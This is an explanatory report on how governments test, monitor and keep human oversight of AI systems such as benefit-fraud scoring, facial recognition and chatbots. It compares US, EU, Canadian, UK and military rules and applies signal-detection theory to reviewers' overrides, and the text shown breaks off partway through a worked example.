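# Testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI systems used by government

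## How governments use AI and where the safeguards apply

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives benefits, whom the police stop, whom to hire, how to treat patients and which targets a military force should strike. The system usually produces a score, a match or a draft, and an official then makes the decision that has legal effect. Three safeguards exist to control this use. Pre-deployment testing checks a system's accuracy, fairness and security before it affects real cases. Monitoring repeats these checks once the system is in use. Human oversight consists of arrangements that allow people to understand, question, correct or stop the system while it runs.

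Effective oversight requires more than a person's presence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection law within the EU's own institutions, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight is effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An official who signs every file and never catches an error would not be providing effective oversight under either definition.

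### Four kinds of system

A risk score estimates how likely a person or a case is to turn out a certain way. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The advance helps new claimants pay their bills until their first regular payment. According to Counsel's *Good decision making*, an article on automated decisions in welfare, the department trained its model on data about past fraudulent claims. Staff review requests that score above a threshold. Someone has to set that threshold, and a lower one catches more fraud but delays more honest claimants.

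In April 2026, Trendall reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the tool was still in use after five years. That October, a minister said that the department uses no AI model to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are consistent if "directly" is read strictly, because the advances model sends requests to an employee who decides on payment. By November, the department was also testing a model to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

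Matching systems compare two records and estimate whether they belong to the same person. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by, software compares each face with a watchlist, and officers decide what to do about an alert. *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, published by London's Metropolitan Police, reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in a year. This low overall rate doesn't show whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* covers a report by the force in which eight of ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but a test on ten cases could hardly confirm or rule out a real disparity.

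Chatbots and drafting tools generate text. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government services, and more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The developers measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust. Those measurements are especially important for a public chatbot because no official reads each answer before the citizen acts on it. Officials have more opportunity to check what a drafting tool produces. For example, 400 users in 22 local authorities trialled Minute, which transcribes and summarises meetings, according to UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. A public servant who attended the meeting can check the summary while they still remember what was said.

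An AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as searching, writing to databases or sending messages, with little step-by-step instruction. The UK government wants agents to deal with public services on people's behalf. Government Technology's *Companies invited to work with government on agentic AI* lists filling in forms and booking appointments among the first tasks, and changing an address and registering with a doctor as later possibilities. Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI admin helpers to boost convenience for citizens* says agents could be in national use as soon as 2027. In January 2026 the trade association techUK (2026) described a government partnership with the AI company Anthropic to build an optional assistant, initially for jobseekers, and expected a pilot later that year. Agents complicate oversight because one wrong step can affect several later ones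 before anyone checks.

### What sets public use apart

People who need Universal Credit can apply to only one department, so they cannot avoid a poor scoring tool by applying elsewhere, as someone turned down by a bank can. They can choose whether to use the jobseekers' assistant, but they cannot opt out of a fraud check on an advance.

Government decisions also carry legal force. A decision to refuse a payment, for example, stands until the agency withdraws it or an appeal body overturns it. US federal policy defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

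That power carries duties to give reasons and allow a challenge. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asks for explanations that let the person affected understand, review and contest an automated decision. But these duties were developed for human decision-makers and are not straightforward to apply to automated systems. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, told Trendall that people cannot exercise their rights unless they know when a tool has played a part in a decision about them. Yet the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) withheld 17 fields of its public record on the advances model, saying the details could help fraudsters. This secrecy may well be justified, but it leaves a claimant with less to argue against than an ordinary refusal letter would.

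### One benefit claim from form to appeal

Suppose Dana, a cleaner with irregular hours, applies for help with her rent. The agency uses a tool that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to meet the eligibility rules. Claims that score 60 or more go straight to payment. The rest go to an official with a recommendation to refuse. Dana qualifies, but her employer has just paid her six weeks of overdue wages at once. The tool treats the sum as her normal monthly income, scores her claim at 35 and recommends refusal.

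Testing should have come long before Dana filled in the form. The agency would have run the tool on old claims whose correct outcome it knew, counted the errors, compared them between groups of claimants and checked whether anyone could tamper with the system. It would also have written an impact assessment, an analysis of the tool's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. These tests would reveal Dana's problem only if the old claims included enough people with irregular pay and officials had decided those claims correctly.

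A tester has to compare the tool's results as well as check its inputs. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, accepted DWP's assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the advances model (IMA, 2026). But DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. This can happen because other characteristics of a claim can vary with nationality.

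The reviewer is the official who checks an AI output in a particular case. Reviewers work through a control interface, which consists of the screens, alerts, logs and buttons that show what the tool has done and allow someone to intervene. An override is a decision to depart from the AI's recommendation. Dana's reviewer would make one by opening the payslips, noticing the back pay and approving the claim. Reviewers' performance can be described by the hit rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that they override, and the false override rate, which is the share of right outputs that they override. If reviewers override 60 of 100 wrong recommendations, the hit rate is 60%. If they also override 45 of 900 right recommendations, the false override rate is 5%, and they have introduced 45 new errors.

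Dana's reviewer may instead glance at the 35 and refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, and it can make a formally human decision automatic in practice. A lack of practical authority has the same effect. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the power to change the category, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

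Agencies can design systems to reduce automation bias. According to DWP's published record of the advances tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee who reviews a request sees no risk rating and is not told that the model sent it. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, so a request's arrival in the queue is weaker evidence that it was flagged as suspicious. But this means the employee cannot tell the claimant that a model selected the request. A tool can also pass hard cases to an official. EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with declared income. Such an alert would have stopped Dana's claim from reaching the reviewer as a plain recommendation to refuse.

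If the reviewer refuses, Dana can appeal. Someone with the power to replace the decision will then see her payslips, but only after she has gone without the money, and appeals help only people who know how to bring them. An appeal may also not examine the tool. DWP provides for appeals against payment decisions "as standard, with no distinct process for the model". If the model flags a claimant and an employee then approves the claim, the claimant has no refusal to appeal, though the check delays payment by a median of one day.

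Meanwhile, the agency monitors the system across thousands of claims, mainly to detect drift, a change in the cases, the data or the system that makes earlier test results unreliable. For example, a large employer might switch from monthly to weekly pay, or Parliament might change the income rules, and a tool that passed its tests in January could be wrong far more often by June. To detect drift, the agency has to check some of the claims the tool didn't flag as well as those it did. DWP makes a similar comparison using its control group, and says the model is around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

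In its fairness assessment, the department found that the model flagged requests from some older age groups more often, and that those flags were less often correct. It concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and decided to retrain it while continuing to use it. A flag counted as correct if an employee had refused payment, so any mistakes by employees affected the model's measured accuracy.

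### Three levels of human control

Dana's reviewer controls one decision at a time. Lawyers and engineers often call this a "human in the loop", meaning that nothing takes effect until a person approves it. DWP relies on this arrangement when it describes human intervention as the "ultimate safeguard" for the advances model. A person approves the payment, but the model still selects whose payment needs checking.

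Nobody approves the claims that score 60 or more in Dana's agency. A supervisor could monitor them in bulk, with the power to pause payments, move the threshold or pull a suspicious batch for review. The supervisor could spot patterns that a single file doesn't show, such as a sudden rise in refusals for cleaners, but would miss most individual errors. This second level of oversight depends on good measurements and on intervening quickly enough. It is also the most likely arrangement for AI agents, which may take too many actions for anyone to approve each one.

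The third level is the decision whether to use the system at all. Ministers, agency heads, legislatures and courts hold this power, and the reviewer usually does not. This decision needs its own evidence, because two facial recognition deployments with similar false alert rates had very different results. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. That is about three false alerts per million faces, close to the Metropolitan Police's four. But the Metropolitan Police credit their system with more than 2,100 arrests, and they won a court challenge to its lawfulness. It is unclear from the station figures whether the cameras missed wanted people or whether none walked past, and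 someone deciding on a wider rollout would want to know.

It is also unclear whether the advances model saves more than it costs. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told Parliament that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model in three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. The department did not tell Trendall's colleagues whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. Before the model was introduced, every applicant had to attend a face-to-face meeting, so a fair assessment would also count the trips that honest claimants no longer make. Staff reviewing individual requests could not weigh these factors from the case file in front of them.

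Gaube and colleagues divide the work differently, by who monitors what. Their real-time layer corrects single outputs, their systemic layer retrains or redesigns the system based on many outputs, and their compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. Information needs to pass between the layers. If Dana's reviewer fixes her claim but doesn't report the error, the tool will make the same mistake with the next late payslip.

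### The kinds of evidence

Laws and policies set out what an agency owes Dana, but finding out whether the safeguards work takes evidence, which comes in several forms. Theory can show when a reviewer's overrides remove more errors than they add. Tests before deployment measure how often a tool errs on cases whose correct answers the testers already know.

Researchers run experiments to find out what reviewers do with wrong recommendations. They plant errors, vary the advice or the control interface, and count the overrides. Experiments can isolate a cause, but the participants seldom face a real backlog or a real manager. Field studies follow officials who do, and can show how AI advice changes their decisions, although it is often hard to establish which decision was right. Monitoring and audit data show whether errors increase after launch or affect one group more than others.

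Interviews can show why people who oversee agents step in or hold back, which a count of interventions cannot. Inquiries reconstruct how a particular failure happened and who knew about it, often from documents that researchers could not otherwise obtain. Because they start from failures, they cannot give a failure rate. Compliance records include AI use case inventories, which are agencies' published lists of the AI systems they use or plan to use. These records can show whether an agency reported its systems and completed the required checks, but not whether those checks would have caught Dana's back pay.

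## What the written rules require

The agency's duties to Dana depend on where it operates. A US federal agency would have to follow a White House memorandum whose main deadline has passed. An agency in the European Union would face more detailed duties, but most will not apply until December 2027. A Canadian department would first have to assess how much harm its tool could do, and the result would determine the safeguards. All these rules require testing, monitoring and human oversight, but none sets an error rate that every tool must meet or a hit rate that reviewers must reach.

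### High-impact AI in US agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how federal agencies operate, gives them their instructions on AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which officials usually call M-25-21. OMB wants agencies to adopt AI faster and requires minimum safeguards for high-impact AI.

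An AI system is high-impact when an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for deciding or doing something that is binding or has legal, material or other significant consequences in one of six areas: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; and strategic assets such as classified information. OMB also lists 15 groups of uses that it presumes are high-impact, including deciding eligibility for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency that thinks a listed use falls outside the definition has to explain why in writing to its chief AI officer, who can overrule it at any time.

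Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the definition, so Dana's tool would count even though an official signs the refusal. A tool that only selects claims for checking, like DWP's advances model, is a harder case. The agency could argue that the employee's own enquiries are the principal basis for any refusal, and OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without meeting the definition. But the model's output is the only reason a flagged claimant waits longer. Whether any of the safeguards apply depends on how the agency reads "principal basis".

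M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, which other policies govern. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Suppose Dana's agency replaced its tool with a short program that treats the latest payslip as normal monthly income and rejects anyone above a limit. The program would make the same mistake about her back pay, but the agency would not have to give her any of the safeguards in the memorandum. OMB's test is whether a system learned from data, however simple it is.

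### Seven minimum practices

An agency must first test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world, and prepare plans to reduce the risks. Vendors often keep their code, models and data to themselves, so OMB allows black-box tests, which examine only a system's inputs and outputs. The agency can query the system and observe its outputs, or give test data to the vendor and receive the results.

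These methods differ in how much the agency has to trust the vendor. With direct access, Dana's agency could enter pairs of claims that are identical except for one late payslip, and see how much the score falls. If the vendor runs the test, the agency has to trust that the vendor reports the results honestly and didn't train the tool on the test claims. Training on them would make the tool look more accurate than it is. OMB advises agencies to check for this when they buy AI, though their access depends partly on the contract.

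Before deployment, the agency also has to complete an impact assessment. This covers the system's purpose and expected benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. An independent reviewer, who works for the same agency but must have had no part in developing the system, then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the assessment and to the official who signs to accept the risk, but OMB does not require that official to agree with them. A reviewer who noticed that the test claims included nobody with irregular pay could put this on record but could not stop the launch.

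Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor it through testing and periodic human review "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect drift, including changes in the setting where people use the system. Operators need periodic training specific to the system. OMB lets each agency set the intervals.

The agency must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", a phrase that leaves much open to interpretation. A fail-safe, which limits the damage when something goes wrong, is required only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". For example, Dana's agency might build a fail-safe that holds back all refusals if their number doubles overnight. But an agency that has always sent refusals immediately could argue that such a pause is inconsistent with its existing practices.

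The remaining duties concern the public. People affected by an AI-enabled decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and an agency can adapt an existing appeals process. Users and the public should be able to submit feedback "where appropriate". These qualifications are reasonable for an office that has to write one policy for hospitals, prisons and tax collectors, but they make it hard to show that an agency has broken the rules.

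### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, people should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so a pilot in one large regional office could affect thousands of claims like Dana's.

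A waiver exempts a particular system from one or more of the practices. To grant one, the chief AI officer must conclude in writing that compliance would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, and must confirm it every year. The agency also publishes a summary, as far as law and policy allow. OMB also makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, so the same person has reasons both to enforce the practices and to waive them.

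Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. An agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function of a high-impact system that does not comply, and must stop using a system whose risks it cannot properly reduce. Agencies' inventories and reviews by watchdogs may show whether they have done so. Dana could not demand compliance, because OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. She would have to rely on whatever appeal rights benefits law already gives her.

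### What survived from the 2024 policy

M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's policy, M-24-10, which OMB issued in March 2024 as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It kept much of the earlier policy's structure. The two have almost the same "principal basis" test, black-box methods, grounds for a waiver, and exclusions for national security systems and for software that only follows human-written rules. M-25-21 merges the earlier policy's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. Both policies require an agency to stop using a system that does not comply.

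OMB's 2024 policy included two duties, since removed, that would have mattered to Dana. Agencies had to tell people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, and let them choose a human alternative where practicable. The opt-out did not extend to tools used solely to detect fraud, but Dana's tool scores eligibility. Without notice, the right to appeal is also weaker, for the reason Selman gave about DWP's tool.

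The earlier policy was also more specific about testing. It required agencies to test whether a system's accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups, and to repeat their tests in real-world conditions at least once a year. M-25-21 still requires agencies to plan against unlawful discrimination and to monitor for breaches of civil rights law, but it does not expressly require them to compare error rates between groups. DWP discovered its model's problem with older claimants by making this kind of comparison.

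OMB also changed when agencies must have a fail-safe. In 2024, it required one wherever a person could not practicably intervene immediately. In 2025, it required one only "when practicable". An agency can now argue that a fail-safe is impracticable even for a system that acts too fast for a person to stop.

OMB said it wanted to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". Agencies may carry out the shorter list of seven broad duties more faithfully than a longer, more detailed one, but only compliance records can show whether they have.

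### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a law rather than an internal instruction, and it divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that buys a scoring tool is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III defines to include most sensitive government uses, such as those in public benefits, policing, hiring, migration and the courts. The Act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

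Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its control interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that this oversight is meant to reduce risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy and security.

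The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. For Dana's claim, the provider might display a warning next to the score of 35 that the tool handles irregular pay badly, and a button to set the score aside. A supervisor would need a way to halt the tool for everyone, which would prevent further errors but would not reverse the refusals the agency had already sent.

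Remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, requires a stronger check. A deployer cannot act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. How much this helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, 4% of false matches will get past both. If the same blurred photograph misleads both, the figure could be close to 20%. EU or national law can remove the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate, and these are the areas where governments have most reason to use the technology.

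The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency that deploys an AI system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". That wording addresses the problem in the Polish job centres, where advisers could override the system only in theory. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. Police who use facial recognition on recorded images in a targeted search need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions.

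Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The agency describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to the regulator. This assessment overlaps with the American one but focuses more on the people affected. Dana's agency would have to consider claimants with irregular pay as a group, but it could miss them if nobody there thought of them.

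### Which European duties apply now

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

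Systems that public authorities already use have longer to comply. Existing high-risk systems come under the Act when their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If Dana's agency launched its tool in November 2027, it could use the same design for more than two and a half years before the duties applied. The grace period covers a system's type and model rather than each copy, so a second agency could start using the same unaltered tool in 2029 and still benefit. This saves vendors from recertifying products that have not changed, but it also rewards agencies for choosing an older design.

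The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, so the standards will determine much of what "effective" oversight means in practice. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept up to date by the European Parliament's research service. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a *Human oversight guideline* that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

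Some of the Act already applies. Its bans on certain practices, including harmful forms of social scoring, have been in force since February 2025. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. Agencies must also support their staff's knowledge of AI, but since the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level. The same amendments allow deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but do not require anyone to look for bias. Separately from the Act, EU data protection law still restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

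The amendments changed Article 27 but not the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Under the amended Article 27, an agency can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment and will get a template questionnaire from the Commission's AI Office. This will reduce paperwork, but it could also encourage an agency to copy its privacy analysis when the main danger to someone like Dana is a wrongful refusal.

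Even when Article 14 applies, regulators will have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists with empirical tests of whether oversight works. A checklist is quick and could confirm that Dana's reviewer has an override button, but only a test with deliberately wrong recommendations would show whether the reviewer overrides them. Such tests take time, and their results may not apply to another office.

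### Who is responsible for automation bias

The AI Act names a psychological tendency, automation bias, which is unusual for a legal text. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of it, but Article 26, which governs the organisations that employ those people, does not mention it.

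This matters because automation bias has causes that a provider cannot control. The company that sells Dana's agency its tool can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot reduce her caseload or stop a manager from asking why she overrides the tool more often than her colleagues do. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still be subject to it, and they also question whether the law should require awareness rather than regulate the risk of over-reliance directly.

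Enforcement would also be difficult. If Dana's reviewer accepts the wrong recommendation, a regulator cannot easily tell whether the reviewer relied too much on the score or read the payslips and made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable.

The agency's duty under the Act to provide competence, authority and "necessary support" could plausibly be read to cover workload and management pressure, and a court may eventually read it that way. But an agency could also satisfy the wording with a training course and a job description. In the United States, the 2024 policy required agencies to provide training to combat automation bias. M-25-21 dropped the reference to automation bias, so federal agencies now have only a general duty to train operators to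 interpret outputs and manage risks.

### Canada's four levels and the UK's guidance

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, requires stronger safeguards for decisions with greater impact. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are brief and reversible. At level II the effects are moderate and probably reversible, at level III they are high and hard to reverse, and at level IV they are very high and irreversible.

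A system can make decisions without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person has to make the final decision at the two higher ones. Expert review starts at level II and becomes more demanding at level IV. At every level, departments have to test for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. The directive also covers software that follows written rules, so it would apply to the simple payslip program that M-25-21 doesn't cover, if that program made or assisted an administrative decision.

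Much depends on the level, which is a problem because the department fills in the questionnaire itself. Dana's agency might reason that an appeal can restore her rent support, which would point to level II. If she loses her flat while waiting for the appeal, the harm looks more like level III. Level II would allow the tool to refuse her without any reviewer, while level III would require a person to decide.

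The UK relies on guidance and general law. The government's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) calls for departments to have "meaningful human control at the right stages". Where nobody can check each answer, as with a public chatbot, it recommends thorough testing before launch and regular checks afterwards. Central departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools, as DWP has done for its advances model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more freedom to fully automate significant decisions, but they must let people contest those decisions and obtain human intervention. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so British agencies, too, have to work out how much a reviewer must do for the involvement to count.

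### Autonomous weapons

For military systems that its own memorandum does not cover, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which they may do when deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

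The military's testing duties are more concrete than those of civilian agencies. It must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and retest it after changes. Operators need a control interface they can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or seek further instructions. M-25-21 requires this kind of fail-safe only when practicable.

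Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Some defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt, such as those that protect a base or ship against attacks too fast for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A program that only recommends targets to an officer does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, so it does not need this review. That officer is in much the same position as Dana's reviewer, with far more at stake and perhaps less time.

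### Who must test, monitor and intervene

| Rules | Testing before use | Monitoring during use | Intervention | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21, high-impact AI | The agency tests the system and completes an impact assessment, with an independent reviewer from inside the agency | The agency, where feasible, at intervals it chooses | Trained operators; a fail-safe when practicable; the agency stops non-compliant uses | Agencies had to document compliance by 3 April 2026 |
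| EU AI Act, Annex III uses | The provider tests the system; a public body assesses its effect on fundamental rights | The provider and the agency | People whom the agency assigns, using override and stop functions that the provider builds; two people confirm biometric matches, with exceptions | 2 December 2027; for systems public authorities already use, 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
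| Canada's directive | The department tests for bias and scores the impact; experts review from level II | The department, at all levels | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Now |
| UK guidance and data protection law | The department | The department, through regular checks | Staff at "the right stages"; people can obtain human intervention in significant decisions made solely by automated means | Now |
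| US Directive 3000.09 | The military tests under realistic conditions; senior officials review most autonomous weapons | The military tests again after changes | Commanders and operators, who need not approve each strike | Now, under the 2023 version |

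## When a human reviewer can improve on the system: the theory

Most rules on government AI require a person to oversee the system, but that person can also make mistakes. If Dana's reviewer corrects some of the tool's errors but introduces others, claimants are better off only when the corrections outweigh the new errors. Theorists have tried to specify what a reviewer needs to be able to help, and how accurate the reviewer has to be.

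### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They set four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for oversight to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can change the outcome. Dana's reviewer has it if approving her claim leads to a payment. A reviewer lacks it if they have only "pseudo-options", which are controls that make no real difference, such as a broken stop button or an override that the office ignores by default.

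A reviewer has epistemic access when they know enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and how to fix it. To help Dana, the reviewer needs to see her payslips and know that the tool can mistake back pay for regular income, but they don't have to follow every calculation.

Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues include sustained attention in this, so a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander does not allow effective oversight. Lack of time can also undermine the other conditions. A reviewer with 30 seconds per claim cannot learn enough from the file, and if the tool sends its refusals before anyone has opened them, the reviewer has no power over the outcome.

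A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other interests. They can lack these intentions without malice. For example, a manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct a hiring tool's unfairness may find that these duties conflict. Being accountable for explaining a decision may make reviewers more careful, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, some will accept a bad recommendation to avoid the paperwork.

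Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different controls. Their conditions work well for identifying what a reviewer lacks, but they do not show how many errors a reviewer who meets them will catch, or how many correct recommendations that reviewer will overturn.

### Twelve flawed assumptions

EDPS uses the same four conditions and lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight.

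| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will work in the conditions its designers expected | Real cases fall outside them, as Dana's back pay does |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not detect that a case is unusual, or may have no way to pass it on |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The recommendation frames the choice before the reviewer has made one |
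| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person may accept the output mainly because a system produced it |
| Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences if they override a recommendation that proves right |
| People and machines work better together | Human slowness and bias can combine with the machine's inflexibility |
| Operators have the means to override | The controls may be slow or unclear, or the information may come too late |
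| Explanations improve oversight | They can clarify routine cases while hiding the system's weakness in unusual ones |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Many errors are subtle, and the organisation may test less because it expects people to catch them |
| Operators know what to do | Nobody may have told them when to step in |
| Operators are able to do the task | They may be distracted, or have to take over suddenly |
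| Operators have fitting intentions | Their targets may reward speed over accuracy |

Several of these failures have occurred in government. England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, staff could override the automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume.

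EDPS wants an organisation to presume that a process is automated, and protect people accordingly, where staff rely heavily on recommendations. Dana's agency could not then use a signature as proof of human judgement. It would need evidence of what its reviewers do when a recommendation is wrong.

### Finding errors as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose describing that behaviour with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. For a reviewer, the signal is an error by the AI.

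The theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. A count of overrides does not separate the two. A suspicious reviewer and a trusting one could be equally good at reading payslips and still have very different hit rates.

Both qualities can be calculated from the hit rate (H) and the false override rate (F). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

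Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A reviewer who overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones has a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a bias of about 0.5. The positive bias means the reviewer leans towards accepting the tool's recommendations. Someone who overrides at random has a sensitivity of zero, because they override right and wrong recommendations equally often.

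An agency that wants better oversight needs to know whether to change the reviewer's sensitivity or bias. Showing the reviewer the payslips may increase sensitivity. Telling the reviewer to be more sceptical changes only the bias, so it raises both the hit rate and the false override rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test which counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. A fair test also includes true but surprising outputs and counts how often people wrongly change them.

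Langer and colleagues apply the same model to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 8% of eligible cleaners and 3% of eligible office workers. The tool is unfair if fairness means equal error rates, but it may be fair if fairness means treating identical claims identically. A reviewer cannot detect unequal error rates from any single file. Without an agreed standard, nobody can say which of the reviewer's overrides were hits.

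### One thousand recommendations

Suppose Dana's agency sends its reviewers 1,000 recommendations to refuse a claim, and 5% of them are wrong. The reviewers override 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones.

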